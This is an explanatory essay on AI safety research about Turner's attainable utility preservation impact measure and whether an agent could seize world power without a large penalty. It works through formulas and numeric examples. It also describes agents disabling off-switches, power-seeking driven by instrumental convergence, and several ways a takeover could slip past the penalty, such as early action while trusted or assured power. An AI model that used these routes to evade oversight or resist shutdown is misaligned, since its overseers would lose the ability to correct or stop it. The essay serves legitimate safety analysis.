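# Can an AI take over the world without changing its ability to pursue other goals?

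## The question and the ideas behind it

An impact measure scores how much an AI system's actions change the world. Designers subtract this score from the system's reward so that the system prefers plans that do the job with small changes. AI safety researchers study impact measures as a safeguard against badly specified goals, because a system with a bad goal should do little harm if its impact is tightly limited. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP) in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, posted on an online forum for AI safety research. AUP penalises an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whenever an action changes how well the agent could do at goals other than its own.

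In a comment on the post, a reader described a plan that would defeat this method. The plan scores highly on the agent's own goal and the same as doing nothing on every other goal, but it is still misaligned with what people care about. The reader asked whether anything made such a plan implausible, even for an agent that searched arbitrarily hard.

Turner replied that on one reading the plan is provably impossible. Suppose the measure tracks every goal that a computer program could score, and considers what the agent could achieve from its new position, regardless of what the plan itself achieves. Then an action that changes the agent's prospects for its own goal must also change its prospects for some other goal. But no real system can track every goal, and Turner had only informal reasons to think that the result holds for a finite list of goals or that the penalty would be large. One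 of his four reasons was a question. He asked whether an agent could make itself a singleton (roughly, a single power at the top of the world order) and not, "at any step along the way", drastically change its ability to achieve the other goals that the measure tracks.

The reader was not fully persuaded, and restated the worry in Turner's terms as a plan in which no step changes the agent's ability to pursue any of the other goals. Turner acknowledged that no proof yet covered a finite list of goals.

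Whether Turner's guess is right matters because designers do not know how to write down everything people value, and they would not need to do so to penalize changes in an agent's ability to pursue other goals. If no agent can take over the world without such a change, the penalty would apply to a takeover even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

### What a singleton is

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

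The definition leaves open what form the agency takes. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. It could also be a world of separate peoples who all share the same basic values or follow one self-enforcing moral code. Bostrom even imagines a machine that people would hardly ever detect, because it enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leaves them alone. Such a takeover could be hard to recognise by its physical traces, since the machine might disturb very little on the day it became supreme. After that, nobody could stop it from causing any amount of disturbance.

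Bostrom holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable among many independent powers, such as arms races, or a race to colonise space that uses up the resources everyone is competing for. But if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. When a single state ruins its economy, other states may overtake it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers an example to copy. Under a singleton, there would be no other states to do this. A singleton might also last forever, if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Bostrom nonetheless thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one.

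An impact measure contains no notion of good and bad, so if it works as Turner hoped, it would keep a benevolent machine from supremacy just as firmly as a malign one. That is a real drawback if a benevolent machine's supremacy is the only way to end some arms races.

### Why one kind of power might serve many goals

Turner uses instrumental convergence to explain why seizing power would affect an agent's ability to pursue goals it does not have. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same means, such as resources, survival and power, serve many different final goals.

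The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) gave an early statement of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The systems will improve themselves, guard their goals against alteration, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short talk on the same argument, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot's goal doesn't mention survival, but the robot can't play chess once it is switched off. Any action that lets people switch it off therefore scores very low by its own standard, and it will try to stop them. The robot will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, including chess, and its goal gives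 it no reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis and worded it more carefully. He argues that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Even an agent with a very limited goal can have reason to seek resources without limit. If its goal were to make 32 paperclips, it could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as checking sacrificed nothing that mattered to its goal.

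Bostrom means the phrase "a wide range" as a hedge. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent that arrives late among equally powerful rivals may find that they have already secured everything worth taking. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Bostrom speaks of raising the chance that the goal comes about. Turner's measure is slightly different. It uses the best score an agent could expect to reach, which can at least be calculated.

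Omohundro and Bostrom both present convergence as a reason for alarm, while Turner used it as the basis for detecting gains in power. If power serves most goals, an agent that gains power becomes better able to achieve most goals, and that change should be detectable even if designers pick the tracked goals at random. Researchers have since proved theorems on the separate question of how many goals power serves.

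### From the vase to attainable utility

The standard example used to explain impact measures is a robot that might break a vase. Its designers reward it only for reaching the far side of a room, so it has no reason to go round a vase on the shortest path. They could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would then need others for the lamp and the dog, and would eventually forget something. An impact measure should cover what they forget, because the robot can cross the room without breaking anything.

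It is hard to define what counts as a change. One can count physical differences, such as which objects still exist, where the particles are, or which items on a list of variables have new values. Turner had found a dilemma in any method that counts effects on the world. If the agent is penalized for every effect, no matter who causes it, it has an incentive to stop other people from doing things. If it is penalized only for its own effects, it has an incentive to get other people to cause them instead.

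Other researchers counted the situations an agent could still bring about. Their method, relative reachability, penalises an agent when situations become harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing from the start. Breaking the vase is penalised because no later action brings back a room with that vase in it. Turner objected that this method requires a sound way of describing states of the world and the distances between them, and that it does not seem to keep an agent from gaining power.

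Turner's alternative was to look at abilities instead of effects. Attainable utility is how well an agent could do at a given goal if it pursued that goal as well as possible from its present position. Turner compares it to the additional money a person could get within a year by acting optimally, rather than the money they already have. A medical student and a retired person who both have empty bank accounts may differ a lot in how much they could get.

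On this view, impact is any change in attainable utility, whether a rise or a fall. Making one paperclip uses a little wire and energy and leaves nearly every other project as feasible as before. Turning the planet into paperclips lowers the agent's ability to pursue other goals, because it leaves almost nothing for any other project. Inventing a powerful, widely applicable algorithm raises that ability for nearly every goal. AUP penalises both rises and falls. One commenter on the 2018 post found this "really strange", and it is strange as a description of harm. But a penalty on losses alone could fail to prevent a takeover, because a takeover mostly raises ability, at least for the one who takes over.

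People want to preserve their own ability to pursue goals. Turner used the agent's ability as a stand-in, reasoning that human ability is complicated to compute and that using the agent's own gives more desirable behaviour.

To turn the idea into a number, designers need, among other things, a list of auxiliary goals. These are goals other than the agent's assigned one (its primary goal) whose attainable utility the measure tracks. One of Turner's toy examples has an agent on a small grid, beside a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. The agent's primary goal is to have the next square painted. This toy version of the measure counts that goal along with three others: that the square stay unpainted, that the agent be in the closet, and that the agent be outside it. Each goal scores 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if it cannot. Knocking over the bucket rules out only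 the unpainted square, an average change of 1/4. Entering the closet rules out being outside and also puts the paint out of reach, an average change of 1/2. The measure therefore gives entering the closet twice the impact of spilling the paint, even though no one specified that entering the closet is bad.

They also need a baseline to compare the result of an action with. Suppose a person in the robot's room is about to eat some sushi. If the baseline is the room as it was at the start, the missing sushi counts as a change, and the robot has a reason to interfere with the meal. If the baseline is the room as it would be had the robot done nothing, the person eats the sushi in both cases, and the robot gets no penalty for it. Turner uses inaction as the baseline and renews the comparison at every step. For a robot that plans to open a door, walk across the room and sit down, the baseline for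 the walk is a world in which the robot has opened the door and then stood still. The words "at any step along the way" reflect this method, in which each stage of a takeover would be compared with stopping there.

Finally, the designers have to decide how much the distant future counts. The 2018 definition covers a fixed number of future steps. A common alternative is a discount factor, a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now, and about 0.39 once the agent has moved a step closer. With a factor of 0.99, the two values are about 0.90 and 0.91. The same step therefore raises the reward's value about four times as much under the lower factor.

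### Three questions inside one

Turner's remark about singletons contains three questions, and a person could consistently answer yes to one and no to another. The first is whether a takeover changes what the agent can actually do. The second is whether the formula, with its particular goals, baseline and treatment of time, measures that change. The third is whether the measured change is large enough to deter the agent.

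The comparison with money shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a firm offers a clerk the post of chief executive. Whether the clerk could earn more in the coming year by accepting depends on the clerk and the firm, and a clerk who secretly owned the firm already might not. Whether an auditor notices a difference depends on what the auditor examines, and an auditor who tested only the clerk's chess would notice none. A tax on the difference will keep the clerk from accepting only if the tax exceeds what the post is worth.

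The 2018 reader still had this last kind of doubt after hearing Turner's reasons. Even if no plan has a penalty of exactly zero, the reader suggested, a strong enough optimiser might find a "very-interesting-plan" with penalties small enough to accept.

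## The case that a takeover must show up in the measure

Turner doubted that any takeover could have such small penalties, because any action that helps an agent make progress either closes or opens options compared with doing nothing. It is hard to see how an agent could take over the world without doing a lot of both.

Closing options is what economists call opportunity cost. Suppose points A, B, C and D lie in a row, and an agent on C can move one point each turn. Once it moves to B, it can no longer reach D in a single turn. Similarly, steel used for paperclips cannot also be used for a bridge. An agent opens options when it acquires instrumentally convergent resources, which are useful for many goals, such as money or control of a port.

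*Towards a New Impact Measure* counts both gains and losses in the agent's ability to pursue a goal as impact, so a gain for one goal cannot offset a loss for another. If a plan raises the agent's prospects for one goal by 0.5 and lowers them for another by 0.5, the average change is 0.5, not zero. Gains and losses can cancel only within a single goal, when what the agent gives up lowers its prospects for that goal exactly as much as what it gains raises them. A takeover would avoid a penalty only if, at every stage of the plan, each goal on the list either had gains and losses that cancelled in this way or did not depend on power at all.

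### The formulas

Turner represents each goal as a utility function, a rule that gives a score between 0 and 1 to a record of what the agent did and observed. Once people shut an agent down, it observes nothing more, and an empty record scores 0 under every goal.

The attainable utility of a goal u after an action a is:

Q(u, a) = Σ p(o₁) max Σ p(o₂) max … Σ p(oₘ₊₁) u(record)

Each Σ sums over the agent's possible next observations, weighting each by its probability under the agent's own model of the world. Each "max" means the agent then picks the best next action for goal u. The two alternate for m further actions, and u scores the result. Computer scientists call this an m-step expectimax. Suppose an agent unlocks a workshop and expects a 60% chance of finding tools inside. The best score it could then reach for some goal is 0.9 with tools and 0.2 without them. Its attainable utility for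 that goal after unlocking the workshop is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62.

The penalty for an action compares these values with the ones that follow from doing nothing:

Penalty(a) = Σ w(u) × |Q(u, nothing) − Q(u, a)|

This sum runs over all the goals the measure includes. The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts. In the idealised version, which includes every goal a computer program could score, the weight w(u) is 2 to the power of minus the program's length, so each extra bit in the program halves the goal's weight. When the list of goals is short, Turner gives them equal weights.

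Turner's main version measures how well the agent could do at each goal after it takes the action and then waits until its plan would have ended. This catches effects that build up slowly, but it would miss a temporary gain, such as an upgrade that the agent gives itself and later removes. Turner therefore suggests also calculating the penalty from the moment after the action and using the larger figure.

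A penalty of 0.03 means little until designers know what it is worth, so Turner measures it against a small reference action. The designers build a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The agent estimates the penalty for using this device, and that estimate becomes the unit of impact. The designers also choose a number N, the impact budget. The agent then ranks its plans by:

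adjusted utility = u(primary goal) − Σ Penalty / (N × reference impact)

Here the sum covers every action in the plan. An agent could cheat by making the reference action more disruptive, since that would shrink all its other penalties. Turner proposes a flat penalty of 1.01 for any action that the agent expects to have this effect. Designers could also use the smallest nonzero impact among fifty similar actions as the reference, in case making one paperclip turned out to have a large impact.

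The figure of 1.01 is just above 1, the highest score any plan can get on the primary goal. Doing nothing never scores below 0, so the agent always prefers it to an action whose scaled penalty is greater than 1. Later actions can't reduce the total penalty, because each new penalty is zero or more.

### A takeover in numbers

Suppose the measure tracks three goals with equal weight, and an agent is considering a plan to take over the world. The values below are invented to show how the formula works.

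| Auxiliary goal | Attainable utility if the agent does nothing | Attainable utility after the takeover | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map the sea floor | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Breed a blue orchid | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Build a bridge across a strait | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The average change is about 0.72. If making one paperclip has an impact of 0.001 and N is 10, the agent divides 0.72 by 0.01 and gets a scaled penalty of about 72. Since the takeover can earn at most 1, the agent rejects it. The penalty for one paperclip is 0.1, so the agent will make it if that is worth more than 0.1 to its primary goal. The penalty for ten paperclips is 1, which equals the most the agent can earn.

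The takeover would pass only if it changed the three attainable utilities by less than 0.01 on average. The change in the table is about 70 times that, even though none of the three goals has anything to do with governing people.

Spreading the takeover over many small actions does not reduce the total penalty. Suppose the agent divides the takeover into a hundred steps that each change the average by 0.0072. Each step has a scaled penalty of 0.72, which is below the cut-off. But the baseline for each step is the position the agent reached in the previous step, so the changes add up to at least the overall change, and the total penalty is still about 72. The total would be higher if the average both rose and fell, because the formula counts every change in either direction.

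The agent might also take one step, forget its penalty and plan again from scratch. Turner prevents this by carrying past penalties forward for a long period, such as a hundred years. These penalties count against any plan that involves acting, but not against a plan of doing nothing.

The calculation depends on low values in the "does nothing" column. Attainable utility already assumes that the agent acts as well as possible from then on, so a value of 0.20 means that even its best available plan would usually fail. If the agent could have taken over the world at any time, the values in that column would be much higher.

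### No free attainable utility

In Theorem 1, "No free attainable utility", Turner shows that if an action changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes how well the agent can achieve some other goal. This is Turner's main formal result and the basis for Turner's first reply to the reader.

The proof relies on how Turner defines goals. A utility function scores actions and observations, and the agent always controls its own actions. So if an action improves the agent's prospects, it must make some high-scoring observation more likely. If the goal is to see a finished paperclip, an action that makes this observation more likely also helps with every other goal that scores it highly, such as seeing either a paperclip or a staple. The theorem covers all computable goals, so at least one such goal must exist. The same reasoning works in reverse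 for an action that worsens the agent's prospects.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the theorem showed only that the penalty pushes an agent towards inaction, not that it measures impact. Shah called the result "decidedly trivial" for utility functions that score an agent's whole history, but did not say the same of Turner's version, which scores only the history from the action onward.

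A shorter proof suggests that the verdict applies to both versions. Halving every score in the agent's own utility function produces a different function that a computer can still calculate. Any action then changes the agent's prospects for the halved goal by half as much as it changes them for the original. The theorem is therefore true, but the "other goal" may be only the agent's own goal rescaled, so the theorem doesn't show any effect on the agent's ability to pursue goals involving bridges or orchids.

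The theorem also sets no lower limit on the size of the penalty. In the idealised measure, a goal that needs a program of 100 bits has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so a large change in the agent's ability to pursue that goal alone would add almost nothing. The reference action would have a small impact for the same reason. Only the ratio between the two impacts matters, and the theorem does not constrain that ratio. The theorem does not apply to an action that leaves the agent's prospects for its own goal unchanged. Turner agreed that a reader had found an incomplete plan that avoids the theorem this way.

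Shah's sharpest example shows that even an infinite list of auxiliary goals can fail to penalize any action. An agent whose own goal is to stand in a certain spot starts in a world where all the vases and flowerpots are broken and nobody can mend them. Each auxiliary goal gives some weight to intact vases and some to intact flowerpots, in varying proportions, and gives a score of 0 when all of them are broken. The attainable utility of every auxiliary goal is therefore 0 and will stay 0, so the agent is never penalized, whether it walks to its spot or does anything else.

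Turner still had no proof for finite sets and agreed that the example was correct, but argued that an auxiliary set should still work in the real world as long as its scores are not always 0, because real goals depend on power. Shah wanted an argument that covered all possible cases and was sceptical of informal reasoning about what every computable goal would need.

Shah's example shows that using many goals does not by itself protect against a takeover. Protection depends on whether the goals respond to the kind of change that a takeover brings. The example does rely on an odd choice of goals, since a designer would notice that the penalty was always zero.

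### Four reasons to expect a large penalty

Turner gave four informal reasons why a takeover should receive a large penalty even with a finite list. Each relies on a different fact about takeovers, so the reasons fail in different circumstances.

Turner doubted that an agent could take over the world within its budget, which might be the energy needed to make 10,000 paperclips. If it did, the takeover would have used up that budget, and the agent would have been better off just making paperclips.

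This argument is convincing for a takeover that requires factories and armies. It is weaker for one that requires only a few well-chosen messages, because sending an email may take no more energy than bending a wire. The formula also measures changes in attainable utility rather than energy, so an agent that uses few resources to gain a lot will show a large change only if the formula registers its gains. For such a takeover, the argument about resource use is not enough without the argument about gains.

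Turner also replied that if an agent could achieve almost anything with almost no effort, making a paperclip would take it almost no effort too. The reference impact would then shrink, and every other penalty would grow in proportion. In the extreme case, an agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe could reverse anything it did, so its reference impact would be zero. Turner's rules then put a penalty of 1.01 on every action, and the agent does nothing. Turner called this result trivial and unrepresentative. For less extreme agents, the reply works only if the effort needed to make a paperclip falls at least as fast as the effort needed to take over.

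Instrumental convergence is the reason behind the question about singletons. Whatever puts an agent in charge of the world should also make it better at unrelated goals, such as mapping the sea floor or breeding orchids. Turner expected the measure to detect self-improvement in the same way. An upgrade helps the agent only if it makes the agent more capable for at least one step, and during that step a general gain in capability raises attainable utility for nearly every goal.

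The argument depends on the word "general". Suppose an agent builds an army of robots that obey only orders that lead to more paperclips. It could conquer the world with them, but it could not order them to breed an orchid, so its attainable utility for orchids might stay the same. Turner mentioned a possibility of this kind in 2018, self-improvements that work only while the agent is pursuing its own penalised goal, and conceded that they could escape the penalty.

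To deal with such tricks, Turner proposed a separate check called intent verification, which adds a penalty of 1.01 to any action that does not improve the agent's prospects for its primary goal compared with doing nothing. Limiting the robots to paperclip orders takes effort and produces no extra paperclips, so the check should catch it. It should also catch an agent that builds a device to detect which goal it is pursuing and then feeds itself observations that keep its attainable utilities constant. The check works best when designers can examine very small actions. If one "action" is as large as going to a shop and buying food, the agent can hide a trick inside something useful.

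Intent verification removes plans that tamper with the measure, but it does not stop a plain takeover, because seizing the world's steel helps an agent make paperclips. The penalty has to deter the plans that remain. Turner thought an ordinary plan for maximising the primary goal was unlikely to happen to avoid the penalty, but listed this as an open question.

Another difficulty is that the formula measures only what an agent is able to see, and an agent can change what it is able to do in the world without changing that. One reader imagined an agent about to play Go online against a friend. The agent secretly redirects the game to a simple program and leaves the friend's name on the screen. It can no longer beat the friend, but everything it sees from then on looks the same, so a utility function that scores those later observations shows no loss. Turner replied that this utility function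 never depended on who the opponent was, with or without the switch, but also promised to fix a related flaw in the calculation.

A takeover changes an agent's chance of being shut down. People would presumably try to switch off an agent they caught seizing power, and a successful takeover would prevent them from doing so. An agent that is off scores 0 on every goal, so a change in this chance raises or lowers all its attainable utilities together, even if the goals have nothing else in common.

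In one of Turner's toy examples, an agent can move between three squares, and the measure tracks three goals, one for being in each square. The agent believes a person is 95% likely to shut it down. If it disables its off-switch, then in 95% of cases all three attainable utilities go from 0 to 1, which gives a penalty of 0.95. With a reference impact of 0.5 and N set to 1, the scaled penalty is 1.9, so the agent leaves the switch alone even if disabling it is the only way to reach its goal.

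The penalty for disabling the switch depends on how likely the agent thinks a shutdown is. In a variant of the example where it puts the chance at only 0.1%, the scaled penalty falls to 0.002. If the person then reaches for the switch, the agent's estimate jumps to near certainty and the penalty returns to about 1.9. This protects people who act in time, but does little to stop an agent from disabling the switch early, while everybody still trusts it, if it would gain more than 0.002 by doing so.

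The sea-floor agent gives a similar result. Its three attainable utilities average 0.2. Suppose a takeover only removed the risk of shutdown. If that risk was 1%, the average would change by 0.002, giving a scaled penalty of 0.2. This effect alone would rule out the takeover only if the risk was above 5%. Turner recognised that an agent would still do small, bad things if it was practically sure nobody would find out.

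A measure that is too sensitive also causes problems. Shah pointed out that almost any action might make people slightly more likely to turn the agent off. If people understand and accept the paperclip device but are a little wary of everything else, the agent may be unable to do anything else. Turner thought this might be true and kept changing his mind about whether it was a fault.

**Tracking the agent's own goal.** Designers could add the agent's primary goal to the list of tracked goals, or track only that goal. Any gain in the agent's ability to achieve it would then show up in the measure. Unlike the other three reasons, this one is a matter of logic. It also addresses Shah's example of the broken vases, because once standing in the right spot is a tracked goal, any action that changes the agent's prospects of getting there incurs a penalty.

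However, the measure also responds to ordinary good work. Building a better paperclip machine and conquering a continent both make an agent more able to produce paperclips, and the measure differs between them only in how much it increases. Turner still found the idea elegant, and a revised penalty in 2020 relied on it.

Turner also suggested tracking a goal that scores 1 whenever the agent is switched on. A takeover may barely change this score, even though it seems to measure power directly because an agent only has to survive to do well. If an agent already expects to stay on with 99% probability, its attainable utility is 0.99, and ruling the world could add at most 0.01. For a trusted agent, this measure gives the same weak evidence of a takeover as the chance of shutdown.

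The hardest case for these arguments would be a takeover that needs few resources, attracts little attention and serves few goals besides the agent's own. Turner's arguments make such a plan look contrived but don't rule it out, and the reader's original worry was about an optimiser that searches through contrived plans.

### Power as a common currency

If these reasons hold, it should hardly matter which auxiliary goals the designers choose. Turner conjectured that this is true for advanced agents because there is a "common utility achievement currency of power". A change in a person's wealth affects how much they can afford of almost any shopping list. Turner expected a change in an agent's power to affect its ability to achieve a random list of goals in the same way.

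Turner thought that the choice of auxiliary goals would matter for weaker agents. A robot on a factory floor should have goals related to cleaning or stacking pallets, since it may not understand how its abilities are connected. Turner expected the method to become more reliable as agents became more capable, and fully robust some time before they reached human level. A stronger agent would see that controlling a power station affects its ability to pursue a goal involving orchids, and would include this effect in its penalty.

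Turner used simplicity to argue for the conjecture. If people can recognise an action as hugely impactful without referring to the details of human values, the reason for their judgement is probably simple, and it will apply to many other goals. A meteor strike, for example, ruins the prospects of orchid breeders and bridge builders alike. The idealised penalty gives more weight to simple goals, so it should be large for such an action.

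Choosing goals at random also supports Turner's argument. If power affects the agent's ability to pursue only half of all goals, and designers pick ten at random, the chance that none of the ten is affected is 1 in 1,024. Even a small share of affected goals may be enough for the penalty to stop the agent. In the earlier example, if a takeover raised the agent's ability to pursue just one tracked goal in fifty by 0.7, the scaled penalty would still be 1.4. The argument therefore doesn't require power to help with most goals, provided that the gains are large and the budget is small.

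But these odds assume that the plan is fixed before the designers draw the list. An agent that sees the list first can look for a plan that happens to spare all ten goals, and the 1 in 1,024 chance doesn't measure how hard that search would be.

Small-scale experiments give the conjecture some support. *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, a post from December 2018, reports low-impact behaviour even when the auxiliary goals are random. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that a single randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects. Neither study involved an agent that could take over a world or that was looking for gaps in its list of goals.

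### From takeovers to catastrophes

An agent might cause a disaster without taking over the world, so a measure that detects every takeover could still miss some disasters. In February 2020, Turner proposed a link between disasters and takeovers, called the catastrophic convergence conjecture. According to the conjecture, when a goal conflicts with what people want, the best plans for achieving it tend to be catastrophic because the agent has an incentive to gain power.

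Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. A meteor strike is an objective catastrophe because it does this to many agents with very different goals. Competition for power can have a similar effect. If one agent secures the land, energy and factories for itself, the others can do less, even if that agent doesn't hate anyone.

The conjecture combines two claims. One is that humanity's prospects remain reasonably good as long as people keep control over the future, since people with energy, time and resources can repair a great deal. The other is that an agent would realistically take this control only to serve its own goal better. If both are true, an agent with no incentive to gain power also has no incentive to cause a catastrophe, so designers could prevent catastrophes by penalising gains in power.

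Turner allowed for exceptions. A goal best served by doing nothing may conflict with human values and still be harmless. An agent that wants to hurt people as an end in itself would cause a catastrophe even if it had no motive to seek power. A catastrophe could also happen by accident, and Turner gave the example of an AI that mismanages a power grid and sets off a nuclear war.

Victoria Krakovna, another AI safety researcher, thought that accidents were a bigger problem than this suggests. Pandemics and accidental nuclear wars can happen without anyone taking over the world. An AI asked to design new viruses might let one escape that kills most people on Earth, without gaining power or advancing its goal. Shah was more sympathetic to the conjecture because he thought safety work should aim mainly to stop AI systems from causing catastrophes intentionally, rather than to guarantee that they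 never make mistakes.

Krakovna's example weakens the claim that limiting an AI's power would prevent catastrophes in general. It does not affect the claim about singletons, because an escaped virus does not put the AI in charge of anything. The conjecture does not support the singleton claim, because it connects catastrophes to gains in power, and designers would still need a formula that detects those gains.

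Turner's estimates from the end of February 2020 reflect this gap. Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true and, assuming it was, an 85% chance that an agent correctly following the idea behind AUP would not cause a catastrophe. Together these imply a chance of about 60% that the conjecture is true and such an agent would avoid catastrophe. Turner gave only a 25% chance that any simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

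## The objection that a capable agent had the power all along

The takeover in the sea-floor example received a large penalty because the agent's attainable utilities were low if it did nothing. They would not be low for an agent that was able to take over the world. If controlling the world would help such an agent map the sea floor, its best mapping plan already starts with a takeover. Its attainable utility for that goal is therefore high before it acts, and carrying out the takeover adds little to it.

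Instrumental convergence strengthens this objection. The more controlling the world would help with a goal, the more the mere possibility of gaining control raises the value of the agent's starting position.

### A reader's question and Turner's concession

Turner had restated AUP as a penalty on an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. A reader raised an early version of the objection, asking whether an agent that can become more able doesn't already have that ability. Turner replied that an agent that can get a return of 10 from its current position is very different from one that has taken over the planet and can get 100 with high probability.

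There is such a difference, but the reply doesn't explain why the first agent can get only 10. If it could reliably take over the planet, its attainable return was close to 100 from the start. A figure of 10 would make sense if the takeover had a 10% chance of success and failure returned nothing. In that case the agent that ends up with 100 has been lucky, and it is not obvious that a penalty on its actions would reflect that luck.

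Shah made the point more generally in 2020, in response to a series of posts in which Turner defined impact as a change in what an agent believes it can attain. These beliefs change only when the agent did not fully predict what happens. In a deterministic world, where every action has one fixed result, an optimal agent predicts everything, so nothing it does has an impact by this definition. Shah added that this was fine in practice, because nobody will have perfectly optimal agents.

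Turner agreed, and thought the argument also applied to worlds that involve chance. Turner asked what people are comparing against when they think an agent is gaining power. In a sense the agent "always had" that power, and people are only now realising it. This made Turner more pessimistic about finding a clean formal version of "don't gain power". Turner suspected that people use a possibly clumsy rule of thumb to judge that someone else is becoming powerful.

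Turner still defended the idea behind the formula, arguing that people intuitively think of power as opportunities that a roughly human-level intelligence could notice and use. By that standard, an agent that receives a great deal of money gains power even if it foresaw the money. Shah answered that if human intuition sets the standard, many other instructions would also solve the problem, such as "be nice" or "follow norms". Shah granted that power is more likely than niceness to be definable without mentioning people. But such a definition would again be a formula, and the objection applies to the formula. Turner later explained that the claim was just that the idea is correct, and that this should make people only slightly more confident that an actual implementation would restrain a superintelligent agent.

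The argument also applies to real systems, which are not optimal. Turner and Tadepalli point out in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. Such an agent could overlook a way to take over the world for months and then find it, and its estimate of what it can attain would jump. The penalty would still miss the jump, because it compares acting with doing nothing and the agent uses the same beliefs to evaluate both. Once the agent knows of the plan, both values include it, because an agent that does nothing this turn can start the plan on the next.

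### Why an agent cannot expect its own ability to rise

Turner calls the relevant principle conservation of expected attainable utility. If an agent pursues a goal optimally, its attainable utility for that goal today equals the probability-weighted average of what that utility could be tomorrow.

The locked workshop from the previous section shows why. Before the agent looks inside, its attainable utility is 0.62. There is a 60% chance that it finds tools, which would raise the value by 0.28, and a 40% chance that it finds none, which would lower the value by 0.42. Weighted by probability, the rise and the fall are both 0.168, so they cancel. The agent may well end up better off, but it can't expect to gain on average, because the initial value already includes every improvement it expects. A proof in *Towards a New Impact Measure* uses a similar fact, that the agent never expects its model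 of the world to change in any particular direction.

The principle needs two qualifications. First, under a discount factor, attainable utility gradually rises as a reward gets closer and drops when the agent collects it. Second, the equality holds only while the agent acts optimally for the goal in question. If it does anything else, its attainable utility for that goal falls on average, apart from the effect of discounting.

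AUP gives a nonzero penalty because it compares the agent's position after acting with its position after doing nothing, rather than with its position before acting. Doing nothing is usually not the best move, so the agent loses something by pausing, and the formula counts avoiding that loss as a gain in power.

Shah saw some value in auxiliary goals. An agent that acts optimally for its own goal is usually not acting optimally for the auxiliary ones, so its attainable utility for them can change even if nothing surprises it. Shah thought this attainable utility was a good proxy for power, although a proxy can differ from an agent's real ability.

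However, the agent's attainable utilities may fall only after the takeover. Suppose that taking over the world is the best first step towards every auxiliary goal as well as the agent's own. During the takeover, the agent is acting optimally for all of these goals, so none of its attainable utilities falls. They fall later, when it turns the world's steel into paperclips and leaves none for bridges. The measure may therefore heavily penalise using power but barely penalise acquiring it. This gives some protection, since an agent has less reason to take power if using it would bring a large penalty. But by the time that penalty appears, people can no longer switch the agent off.

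### A takeover ten steps away

An invented example, not taken from Turner or Shah, shows how small the penalty for a takeover can get. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 can take over the world in ten steps, and nothing can stop it. Once in control, it has an attainable utility of 1 for every auxiliary goal.

With k steps left, the agent's attainable utility is 0.99ᵏ, which is about 0.904 at the start, when k is 10. If the agent steps forward, it keeps that value. If it pauses, it gains control one step later, which multiplies the value by 0.99. The difference is 0.99ᵏ × 0.01, which is 0.0090 for the first step and 0.0099 for the last. Over the ten steps, the differences add up to about 0.095.

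An observer who knows nothing of the plan might put the agent's prospects at 0.1 at the start and at 1 by the end. This change of 0.9 is more than nine times the change the measure records over the same ten steps.

The result depends heavily on what happens when the agent waits. Suppose each pause has a 50% chance of ending the opportunity for good, perhaps because people are about to notice the plan. A step forward still keeps the full value, but a pause now loses slightly more than half of it. The last step alone differs from a pause by about 0.5.

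Risk in the plan itself has a different effect. Suppose waiting is safe, but each of the plan's ten steps has a 10% chance of failing permanently. The agent's attainable utility is then only about 0.32 at the start, and it rises to 1 if all ten steps succeed.

| Situation | Attainable utility at the start | Difference made by the last step | Sum over ten successful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing can stop the agent | 0.90 | 0.0099 | 0.095 |
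| Each step forward has a 10% chance of failing | 0.32 | 0.0089 | 0.056 |
| Each pause has a 50% chance of losing the opportunity | 0.90 | 0.50 | 4.8 |

In the middle row, the agent's ability more than triples, yet the measure registers even less than in the top row. Nearly all of the rise comes from good luck, and the agent averages over good and bad luck before it compares a step with a pause. This result answers the question that Turner's figures of 10 and 100 left open. It also limits the previous section's claim that the penalties for many small steps add up to at least the overall change. That claim holds when the steps themselves cause the change, but a change that comes from luck can be much larger than the sum of the penalties.

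The measure is therefore far more sensitive to contested power than to assured power. A person with a permanent right to buy a house at a fixed price gains almost nothing by buying it today instead of tomorrow, while a bidder in an auction that closes tonight may lose the house by waiting. An agent in the bidder's position would incur a large penalty for each step, which is useful because people can still interfere with it. An agent whose power is assured is more dangerous but would incur only a small penalty.

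The sea-floor figures now look like a special case. Attainable utility would be 0.20 after doing nothing and 0.90 after a takeover only if the agent would probably lose the opportunity by waiting.

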